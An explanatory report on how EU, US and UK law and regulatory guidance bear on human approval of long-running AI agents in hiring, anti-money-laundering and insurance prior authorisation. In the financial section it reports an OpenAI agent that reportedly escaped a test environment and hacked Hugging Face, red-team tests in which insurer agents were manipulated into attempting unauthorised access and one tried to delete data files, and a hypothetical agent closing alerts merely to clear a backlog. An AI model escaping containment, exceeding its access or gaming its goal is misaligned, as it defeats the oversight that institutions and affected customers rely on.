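None of the high-risk duties applies in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before the first were due to start. They now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

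The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development. A provider that wants to comply early with Article 14 therefore has little official guidance.

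Article 14's human-oversight duty will not apply to hiring agents until December 2027. A company whose hiring agent already stops for approval because of Article 14 may be preparing for that date, or may wrongly believe that the duty already applies. Preparing early can make sense because, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, checking that an Annex III system conforms to the Act takes several quarters. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked companies to test a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment that some deployers must carry out.

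A company that reads Article 14 of the EU AI Act carefully would add monitoring, alerts and a stop control, but it wouldn't need to require approval for every action. Approval gates in today's agents are therefore weak evidence that the Act is limiting unsupervised runs.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the Annex III duties only if someone substantially modifies them later. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. In principle, the company in Lyon could install its hiring agent in November 2027 and keep using it without meeting those duties. But providers often replace the model inside an agent, and a new model might well count as a substantial modification. The Commission's draft restates the rule but doesn't settle whether it would.

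### Can anyone oversee a multi-day agent?

The dispute over agents is about what happens once Article 14 applies. One view is that Article 14 assumes a person can follow and undo what a system does, and that agents don't allow this. A scoring tool produces one output, which has no effect until a person uses it, whereas the hiring agent takes thousands of steps, chooses its own tools and sends messages to strangers. An error on Saturday affects everything it does on Sunday, and the recruiters may not have time to read the full log.

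The stop button has a similar problem. If the recruiter halts the agent after 1,400 rejections, some candidates have already lost their chance because of a faulty criterion, and the rest are still waiting. This may not be the "safe state" that Article 14 requires. On this view, a high-risk agent would have to work in stretches short enough for a person to follow, and unsupervised multi-day runs would be unlawful in the listed uses.

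The opposing view is that people can exercise oversight before and after the run. Beforehand, they can forbid the agent to use certain data, cap the number of letters it sends in an hour and make it hold every rejection until Monday. Afterwards, they can inspect a sample and reopen bad decisions. This view has support in the Act. Its explanatory Recital 73, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls, where appropriate, for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Article 14(3) also accepts measures that the provider builds in.

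The case for limits and later inspection seems right that Article 14 doesn't require anyone to follow each step. If it did, the stop button and the power to reverse would look incomplete. But limits only stop errors that someone foresaw. An agent can stay inside every limit and still rank women lower than equally qualified men. Inspection on Monday may also come too late for a system that people must be able to oversee while it is in use. The recital calls for both built-in constraints and responsiveness to a human operator, so a company probably can't replace the operator with the constraints.

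The most likely way to comply is to set limits in advance, alert someone on call, and delay actions that are hard to reverse. Unsupervised multi-day runs could continue under this arrangement.

How far oversight rules limit long unsupervised runs depends heavily on how authorities test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. With a checklist, the company might pass by showing a stop button and a name on the weekend rota. In an experiment, an inspector could plant a biased ranking on Saturday and see whether the person on call catches it before the letters go out. Many companies that would pass the checklist could fail the experiment, and they might then shorten their runs.

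Official advice is moving towards stricter oversight of agents. On 16 November 2026, two groups that advise the Commission, one on science and one on ethics, published a non-binding joint statement. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), the groups call for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. Uuk reports that on the same day a forum that advises on the AI Act discussed including agents in its future work.

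### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Data protection law already applies to the weekend run. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human involvement.

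The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. These safeguards apply on request, usually after the decision, so the agent can finish its run.

If no exception applies, a human must take a real part in each significant decision about a person before it takes effect. In ordinary business, this is the closest general EU law comes to an approval gate. The rule doesn't cover the agent's other steps, so the agent could still read, research and rank from Friday to Sunday, but it would have to stop before sending the rejections.

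The company in Lyon might try to rely on the contract exception. European data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need full automation to reach a shortlist. The Lyon company's argument is weaker because it has 3,000 applications.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice made it harder for firms to avoid the rules on automated decisions by giving a human a nominal role at the end of the process. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a lender with a person's credit score, and the lender then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender could have said that a person made the decision and SCHUFA could have said that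 it made none, leaving neither firm properly accountable for the score.

The case concerned a score that passed between two firms, so it doesn't automatically cover an agent inside one company, but its reasoning applies fairly well. If the recruiters accept the agent's ranking unchanged, the ranking may be the real decision. The authorities' guidelines likewise require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. At five minutes per application, a real review of all 3,000 would take one recruiter 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, and the company would lose most of what it gained from the agent. For decisions about large numbers of people, Article 22 could therefore reduce demand much more than a few hours of waiting would.

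The EU may relax this. The AI Omnibus was part of a wider package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A separate proposal in the package would reword Article 22 so that companies could use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The AI Omnibus does not change Article 22, since it amends only the AI Act and the EU's aviation safety and machinery regulations.

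In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with looser rules. Companies may now make most significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement, though tighter conditions apply when they rely on sensitive data such as health records. They must inform the person affected, let them object and provide human intervention on request. A UK employer could therefore let the agent send rejections on Sunday night and deal with objections on Monday.

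This difference offers a way to measure the effect of Article 22. If the article is what limits hiring runs, British employers should let agents send rejections without review more often than similar employers in France or Germany. If the rates are similar, employers' caution or unreliable agents would be the better explanation.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has written the most detailed test of whether a human is really involved in a decision. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. A reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. For example, a recruiter who approves 2,900 rejections in one click would not count.

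If the reviewer passes California's test, the state's rules on automated decisions don't apply. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, human involvement doesn't change a system's classification. California's rules therefore give companies a legal reason to add a real approval gate, but don't require one. A company that lets the agent decide must give people notice, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. In many cases it can offer an appeal to a human instead of the opt-out. The agent can keep making decisions about everyone who hasn't opted out.

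The California rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. In December 2026, that part can affect runs only if companies act ahead of the deadline, which is much closer than the EU's.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before enforcement began. xAI had sued, and a federal magistrate judge put enforcement on hold, according to the legal news site LawFuel. The legislature then passed a narrower bill by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and the governor signed it on 14 May 2026.

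According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Colorado's new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. This wording seems broader than California's, because a tool can materially influence a decision that a person makes. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists the law's main topics as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. Some of the disclosures concern adverse outcomes, such as a decision that materially reduces someone's access to a service or raises its price. Under the 2024 law, human review was part of an appeal after an adverse decision. Review at that stage takes staff time but doesn't delay the agent.

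Colorado's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules in time, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine adds that xAI's lawsuit could delay the law. The federal government has also ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws, so a company that redesigns its agents around Colorado's rules can't be sure how long those rules will last.

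## Financial rules

The general laws do not restrict most back-office finance work, apart from decisions about individuals such as credit scoring. But financial firms also answer to their own regulators, who have written a lot about AI agents since late 2025. Most of their guidance on approving an agent's actions is advisory. Their binding rules mainly require a firm to supervise its business, report suspected crime and look after its customers, whether or not it uses AI.

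Anti-money-laundering work shows the difference because it combines days of reading with a few actions with serious consequences. Suppose a financial group owns a brokerage and a bank in New York and a retail bank in London. On Monday morning it gives an agent a backlog of 600 alerts from its monitoring software, one of them about a café that deposited ten times its usual cash. The agent works until Thursday morning, reading account histories, searching company registers and emailing some customers to ask where their money came from. It closes 540 alerts as innocent, drafts reports to the authorities on the other 60, and puts holds on a few accounts. Nobody watches or approves the individual steps.

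### Brokerages: a duty to supervise, and advice about agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates US brokerages under government oversight. According to *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, Rule 3110 requires a brokerage to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and tailored to its business. The rule is binding and applies to agents as it does to any other tool. It also requires written procedures for a licensed supervisor (a registered principal) to review the firm's transactions. But the firm can focus that review on the riskiest transactions and do it after they happen, and the rule does not require a person to approve each step an agent takes.

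The "reasonably designed" standard is similar to the standard of care in negligence. If the agent closes an alert about a real money launderer, the brokerage has not automatically broken the rule. FINRA would want to know how the firm tested the agent, who received the agent's warnings and how many closed alerts someone checked. Rule 3110 does not itself require approval gates, but it gives firms a reason to add them because a recorded sign-off is easy to show an examiner.

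FINRA's annual oversight reports describe risks it has noticed and practices that firms might consider. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that the 2026 edition, published in December 2025, was the first to discuss the risks of agents. FINRA lists "AI agents acting autonomously without human validation and approval" as one risk. It suggests that firms consider where to have human-in-the-loop oversight, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. The word "where" implies that FINRA expects a person somewhere in the process, but the firm chooses the place. The brokerage could put its only human check on Thursday morning, just before the reports go to the authorities.

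The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the 2026 report as meaning that FINRA expects a firm to use "at least some level of human oversight", or modified quality-control testing, to show that its procedures are reasonable. If testing is a real alternative, the brokerage could try the agent on old alerts with known outcomes and then let it run. FINRA also uses "human in the loop" loosely, applying it in its monitoring advice to regular checks of a model's outputs, which a person could carry out after the run.

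The 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA suggests giving an agent access to as few systems as possible and keeping it out of any that handle trades, payments or changes to accounts. It also suggests that firms log the agent's activity in detail and decide who has the authority to shut it down. Logs and a shutdown procedure don't interrupt a run, but the limit on access can, and it restricts the agent more than an approval gate does. Even if a supervisor agrees that an account needs a hold, the agent has no access to the system that places it, so a person has to do it. That adds a few minutes if the hold is the last step, but it splits the run in two if the agent needs the result to continue.

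Taken literally, this advice would exclude some agents that FINRA knows its members are exploring. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, describes agents that execute trades and agents that do anti-money-laundering surveillance, both with "varying levels of human oversight". Brokerages have used conventional trading algorithms for years without approving each order, so the advice probably reflects doubts about agents in particular. Almazora quotes FINRA's concern that limited auditability may compound the risks of agents that work with little or no human validation.

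FINRA can be explicit when it favours approval of every action. For private credit (loans from lenders other than banks), the 2027 report highlights the practice of having a principal approve every customer's subscription in advance. An agent processing subscriptions at a firm with this practice would have to wait for a person each time. The safeguards that Almazora lists for agents do not include this kind of approval.

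Ruppert states that his observations create no new legal requirements, and the suggestions in the annual reports are not binding either. But a brokerage that ignored them would find it harder to defend its supervisory system after something went wrong.

### US banks: guidance that leaves agents out

The bank in New York has less official text to work with. In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, the danger of relying on a quantitative model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as SR 26-2 and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). Even if it covered them, it would not force banks to add approval gates, because it sets no enforceable standards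 and the OCC says it will not criticise a bank for failing to comply.

The exclusion has a strange effect on the anti-money-laundering review. A fixed rule that flags every cash deposit above a certain size is not a model under the guidance because it has no statistical or economic theory behind it, while a statistical score of how unusual a payment looks is a model. The guidance excludes the agent that reads the resulting alerts and closes most of them, even though the agent arguably has the most influence over the outcome. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 2021 statement specifically about models for anti-money-laundering compliance.

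Banks must still obey the law behind that compliance work. The Bank Secrecy Act requires them to have internal controls, a designated compliance officer, staff training and independent testing, and to report suspicious transactions. They also still have a general duty to operate safely and soundly. If an examiner found that the agent had closed hundreds of alerts without good reason, the examiner could therefore object to a weak anti-money-laundering programme, even though the model-risk guidance doesn't apply.

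In April the regulators also promised a request for information "in the near future" covering banks' use of generative and agentic AI. It is unclear whether they have issued it. A request for information only asks for comments, so it would not change what banks must do.

The Federal Reserve's leadership seems unlikely to push for strict approval rules on routine work. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, reportedly favours lighter regulation where the risk from AI is low (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). Reading account histories might count as low-risk, but deciding whether to report a customer for suspected crime probably would not.

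### The Financial Stability Board's change of emphasis

International guidance has moved closer to requiring approval. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its decisions are not legally binding. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in June 2026, offers financial firms a "menu" of 12 practices. One is human oversight suited to each use's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. Large firms, and firms that use AI in critical functions, may need stronger practices.

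The draft accepted that people cannot continuously monitor agents at scale, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. For example, if the agent takes 100 logged steps on each of its 600 alerts, reading all 60,000 steps at ten seconds each would take 167 hours. The group would need more than two people reading around the clock for all three days. The draft pointed banks towards AI that monitors other AI. Such a monitor slows the agent only when it raises an alarm, but it may miss errors that it would also make.

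The final text came out on 15 October. It calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and for firms to define clear, risk-based triggers that oblige an agent to seek approval, as The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports. This is the clearest call for approval gates in the recent financial guidance on agents. However, the firm chooses the triggers, which determine how often the agent must stop. The group could require approval for every account hold, for any case that involves more than $50,000, or whenever the agent can't explain a payment. The agent might stop six times in three days if only holds need approval, but it would have to ask 540 times if every closed alert did.

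Even then, the agent could work on other alerts while it waited, so the main cost of frequent triggers is the compliance officer's time.

The FSB also dropped a recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warns in the final text that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The employee model has some appeal for supervising agents, since banks already know how to give a new employee a manager and a limited role, and how to allow more freedom after a good first year. But an experienced analyst who has handled 500 alerts sensibly will probably handle the next one sensibly, while an agent with the goal of clearing a backlog might start closing alerts just to clear it. The change weakens the argument for relaxing oversight because of a good record alone, which is how many firms expect to move people from approving actions to monitoring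 them.

A Reuters report in The Express Tribune links the stronger text to feedback on the draft, growing interest in agents and the particular risks they bring. It also says policymakers were concerned about a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the final report in which a large life insurer tested its own agents. Testers could manipulate agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

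An insurer with those test results would want approval gates whatever the FSB recommended. Concerns about explainability and risk have likewise made banks slower to use AI for core financial decisions in customer-facing work, according to the June draft. So the guidance doesn't explain every gate that banks have today. But the final practices could keep some gates in place after agents improve, especially if national supervisors adopt them. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), which covers the June draft, Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors even though they create no new international standard.

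### The case for accountability over approval

Some regulators doubt that human approval is the right requirement. In May 2026, a month before the FSB's draft, executives from the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

A good argument for their position is that a manager who answers for the whole review has a reason to test the agent properly, set sensible limits and require approval where it helps. A junior employee who approves 540 closures individually may add very little. Holding the manager accountable also lets the agent work through the night, unless the manager decides otherwise.

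Accountability depends on someone discovering the failure. A supplier will complain if an agent pays the wrong company, but when an agent closes an alert about a money launderer, nobody complains and the bank may not find out for years. This makes anti-money-laundering work one of the harder places to rely on accountability alone. Accountability can also produce more gates than the FSB's triggers would, because a manager who fears personal blame may demand a sign-off on everything.

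UK financial regulation already relies heavily on accountability. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally answerable for parts of a firm's business, and the Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. In January 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, launched the Mills Review of AI in retail finance. The review's report leaves both regimes unchanged, though A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

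The Mills Review also expects people to move away from approving individual actions. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* summarises the review's "autonomy spectrum", along which a person moves from operating a tool towards setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes. The spectrum's first roles have the same names as those in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's levels of autonomy.

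On 19 October 2026, four days after the FSB's final text, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its work with industry and firms' trials of AI. It introduced no AI-specific rules. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The firm expects more supervisory scrutiny and advises companies to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples. O’Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026) highlights the separate risk that firms depend too much on their AI suppliers.

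A month later, the FCA addressed agents specifically in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company built the agent. They must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy it has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs "in real time and in stress situations". For the London bank, this points to alerts, limits and someone on call who can stop the agent at night, but it doesn't require that person to approve each step. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA also wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

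One of the FCA's November points could interrupt agents that belong to other companies. Albu reports that the FCA asked financial firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an AI agent, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. If a company's account-reconciliation agent tries to pay a supplier overnight, the bank could refuse the payment or ask a person to confirm it, even if the company has fully authorised it. The company can't remove that check by changing its own policy.

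### What the industry says it needs

In November 2025, before any of these documents appeared, the banking trade body UK Finance (2025) said it did not know what regulators expected of human-in-the-loop arrangements for agents. It also warned that when several agents work together, an error in one can spread to the others and make it unclear who is liable.

Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that the FCA's examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. The industry doesn't agree on how much guidance it wants, which is part of the difficulty. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a lobby group's submission, reports that some members favoured non-binding worked examples, while others wanted further clarification only in response to well-evidenced problems. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) welcomed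 the FSB's draft in July and said that generative and agentic AI were expanding what its members could do.

Vague expectations could make long runs harder or easier. A cautious bank may require human approval at every step an examiner might ask about, which would restrict its agents more than a clear rule with two mandatory approvals. A bolder competitor may find no explicit requirement in the same text and require no approvals. The complaints show that firms want to know which steps need human oversight, but not how many long runs the uncertainty has prevented.

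### The three-day review, step by step

The strictest approval duty in the example comes from money-laundering law, which doesn't mention agents. UK regulations require a bank to appoint a nominated officer, who must consider any suspicion reported by someone in the bank and decide whether there are grounds to report it to the authorities. The rule is written for suspicions raised by employees, so it doesn't quite fit an agent's findings, but the London bank would take a serious risk by letting the agent decide whether to report. US law requires banks and brokerages to report suspicious transactions but doesn't specify that a person must approve each report.

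The table applies each text to the steps of the review. Where a text leaves the choice to the firm, the entries are judgments about how a careful compliance officer would probably apply it.

| Text | Binding? | Steps that need a person | Steps that could run unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Yes | None specified | All, if the firm's supervision is reasonable |
| FINRA 2026 report | No | Wherever the firm decides to put a person | The rest |
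| FINRA 2027 report | No | Account holds, which a person must place | Reading, searching, drafting and probably closing alerts |
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | No | None, since agents are out of scope | All |
| Bank Secrecy Act | Yes | None specified | All, if the bank's controls are adequate |
| FSB final practices | No | Steps that meet the firm's triggers, probably holds, filings and serious closures | Reading, searching, drafting and routine closures |
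| FCA examples and expectations | No, but they explain binding duties | None specified; senior managers answer for the result | All, within limits and with working controls |
| UK money-laundering regulations | Yes | The decision whether to report a suspicion | Everything before that decision |

None of the texts requires approval for reading account histories, searching registers or drafting reports, which take up most of the agent's three days. Emails to customers are riskier, because a careless question could reveal that the bank suspects them, and tipping off a suspect can be a crime. The group could let the agent send a few approved questions by itself and require sign-off for any other email.

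Requiring an officer to approve the 60 reports before the bank files them would delay the work very little. US rules generally give a bank 30 days to file after it first detects the grounds for a report, so the drafts can wait until the officer arrives at nine. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take her 20 hours.

Closing alerts is harder to supervise. Checking all 540 closures at five minutes each would take another 45 hours, so the officer would spend more than eight working days in total on a three-day run. Checking one in ten would take four and a half hours and could wait until after the run, since the bank can reopen an alert, though by then a launderer may have moved the money. The sample would probably miss a single bad closure, but it would be much better at catching a repeated mistake, such as an agent treating every cash deposit by a restaurant as normal.

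Account holds are the one step where waiting for approval could cause harm. If the agent notices at 2 a.m. that a suspect is about to send $200,000 abroad but has to wait until 9 a.m. for approval, the money may be gone. But if it wrongly freezes a small company's account, the company may be unable to pay its staff. Automatic holds wouldn't be new, since banks already let conventional fraud software block card payments. The London bank could let the agent hold a suspicious payment for a few hours and alert an on-call officer, who confirms or lifts the hold. The New York brokerage couldn't do the same if it followed FINRA's suggestion to keep agents out of payment and account systems.

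## Healthcare rules

Health law often specifies which steps need a person, whereas financial regulators mostly let firms choose. Only someone with the right licence may diagnose a patient, prescribe most drugs or, in a growing number of US states, refuse to pay for a treatment as medically unnecessary. This is the strictest form of human in the loop, since neither a manager nor a better agent can take the licensed person's place. But the law usually reserves only the decision itself for that person, so an agent can do most of the paperwork leading up to it.

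Suppose a hospital in Sacramento has 400 planned scans, operations and drug treatments that need prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must agree in advance to pay for them. The hospital gives the backlog to an agent, which works from 8 a.m. on Tuesday until 8 a.m. on Thursday. The agent looks up what each insurer requires, collects the records, writes and files the requests, and books patients in as approvals arrive.

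### Who may refuse care in California

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers insurers' decisions about medical necessity, meaning whether a patient's condition justifies the treatment. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) says AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on this ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny or modify a request on this ground, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A written refusal to the doctor must include the responsible clinician's name and direct phone number.

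The clinician requirement is older than SB 1120, so insurers probably still couldn't let an agent refuse treatment if the AI provisions were repealed. New York requires a clinical peer of the treating doctor to make any refusal. *State AI Health Tracker* points out that New York's law has the same effect on AI without mentioning it.

SB 1120 is less clear about whether AI may approve requests on its own. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to a clinician, and approving a request as necessary is arguably such a determination. But the ban on AI decisions lists only denying, delaying and modifying. The California Department of Managed Health Care's *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans* (2024) applies the clinician requirement only to those three. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools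 in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats the broader sentence. The bill's history supports the narrower reading. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would also have required physicians to supervise AI approvals, but the final text has no such requirement.

This ambiguity makes a large difference to an insurer. Suppose its agent receives 100 requests and recommends refusing 15. At ten minutes per review, clinicians spend two and a half hours if they review only the refusals, but nearly 17 hours if they must also decide the approvals. Under the narrower reading, the agent can approve the other 85 requests overnight without a clinician.

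The ban on delay could also interrupt an insurer's agent. An insurer has 72 hours to decide an urgent request and five business days for most others, but these periods start only when it has the information it reasonably asked for, so an agent that keeps asking for more records postpones the deadline. A regulator might treat an unnecessary request for records as a delay that only a clinician may impose. A cautious insurer would let the agent ask for standard documents and have a clinician approve requests for anything unusual.

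SB 1120 also requires the software to use the patient's own clinical information and not rely solely on data about a group. Regulators must be able to inspect the software, and the insurer must review its accuracy periodically. These rules affect how an insurer builds and tests an agent, but they don't require the agent to pause.

### How far other states go

*Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) counts four states that passed laws against AI denials in 2025, including Arizona and Maryland. Becker's Payer Issues lists seven more laws in *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). The laws differ mainly in how much of a refusal the AI may prepare.

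The weakest version only forbids insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a refusal. Nebraska's law works this way, according to the American Medical Association. An insurer's agent could still read the file, recommend a refusal and draft the letter, as long as something other than the agent's output also supports the decision.

Arizona has a stricter rule for reviewers: the insurer's medical director must review each refusal individually and exercise independent medical judgement. Utah's law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also requires refusals to be based on a reviewer's independent judgement, as RISE's *AI health insurance laws* explains. Washington has allowed only licensed professionals to refuse requests on medical grounds since June 2026. Insurers there must also report each year on refusals that AI assisted. These reports could help regulators notice a clinician who never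 disagrees with the software.

Texas has the strictest law, which bars an automated system from making a refusal "wholly or partly" but lets insurers use AI for administrative support. An agent there could sort the documents, but recommending a refusal might already count as partly making it. The Texas rule therefore also restricts work done before the decision, which Nebraska's mostly does not. The stricter approach makes sense because insurers' doctors have sometimes approved denials in seconds, and a reviewer who starts from a finished refusal letter has little reason to look further.

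Most of these laws do not restrict the use of AI for approvals. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) explicitly allows AI to assist with reviews, "including expedited approvals", but requires a competent licensed professional to review and approve each denial based on medical necessity. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Alabama's law may be broader, since Becker's Payer Issues summarises it as barring coverage decisions made solely by AI, which could include approvals.

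If software can approve requests at almost no cost but a clinician must review every refusal, insurers will probably approve more requests for the cheapest treatments. Suppose a review costs $25 and the clinician agrees with the proposed refusal 80 percent of the time. The insurer then loses money, on average, by sending a refusal to review when the treatment costs less than about $31. Few treatments that need authorisation are that cheap, so the effect is likely to be small.

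### Medicare and the plans that state laws miss

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that provides Medicare benefits, mainly to people over 65. Federal regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, require a physician or other suitable licensed professional to review any refusal of coverage on medical grounds before the plan issues it. This applies whether a junior employee or an AI agent proposed the refusal, but it doesn't cover full approvals.

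The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, explained how this applies to algorithms in its *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024). Software may assist with a decision, but the plan must base the decision on the individual patient. CMS gives the example of a patient recovering in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. If software predicts that she will need, say, 14 days, the plan can't stop paying on day 14 based on the prediction alone. Someone must first reassess her condition.

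The duty to assess a patient before making a decision can delay an agent more than the final sign-off does. A clinician may need five minutes to approve ending payment, but a new assessment may have to wait until a nurse can see the patient. The agent can request the assessment and work on other cases in the meantime, but it can't substitute a prediction, even a more accurate one.

CMS has not added much since. Its April 2025 rule left out a proposal to stop plans from discriminating through AI (Patil and Graham, 2025, *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*). CMS is also testing AI in traditional Medicare, where it pays technology companies to review requests for certain services in six states. Licensed clinicians still decide whether to refuse a request, but doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's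 AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). Having a clinician make the final decision doesn't prevent lost documents or slow replies earlier in the process.

KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that most American workers with insurance through their jobs are in plans where the employer pays the claims itself, and that federal law generally exempts these plans from state insurance rules. Federal law requires a "full and fair" review of these workers' claims, but regulators haven't explained what that means for AI.

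These plans give a rough idea of what insurers would do without a clear duty. Many insurers promised in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical refusals, so the state rules may only require what those companies would do anyway. But insurers can easily abandon a voluntary promise. *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) reports that some had declined to sign an update to the pledge by July 2026. KFF also describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically refusing claims in bulk without considering each patient. The administrator settled, and it may not have used AI. The allegation suggests that at least some companies would let software refuse care if the law allowed it.

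The Trump administration wants Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws. That could remove the newer duties, such as disclosing the use of AI or testing it for accuracy. Older rules that don't mention software but allow only a clinician to issue refusals might well survive.

### The FDA's test for decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted software that helps a clinician decide, if it meets four conditions:

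- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace
- it works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines
- it supports a healthcare professional or gives her recommendations
- she can independently check the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't mainly rely on the software

Software that fails one of these conditions can be a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls such software "device" decision support. Depending on the risk, the developer may need the FDA's permission to sell it.

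The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January. Previously, software had to offer a list of options to be exempt. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that the FDA now won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

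The change makes the exemption easier to get, but the fourth condition could still be a problem for agents. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician can really check a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance leaves open which decisions count as urgent. The guidance also doesn't cover software for patients. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) observes that it doesn't specifically mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

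A long run makes a recommendation harder to check. Suppose an agent spends two days reading 900 pages of records and recommends a diagnosis with links to six passages. A doctor can read the six passages in a few minutes, but she can't tell from them whether the agent overlooked a test result on page 700. The FDA could reasonably decide that she isn't able to check the basis for the recommendation, even though she makes the final decision.

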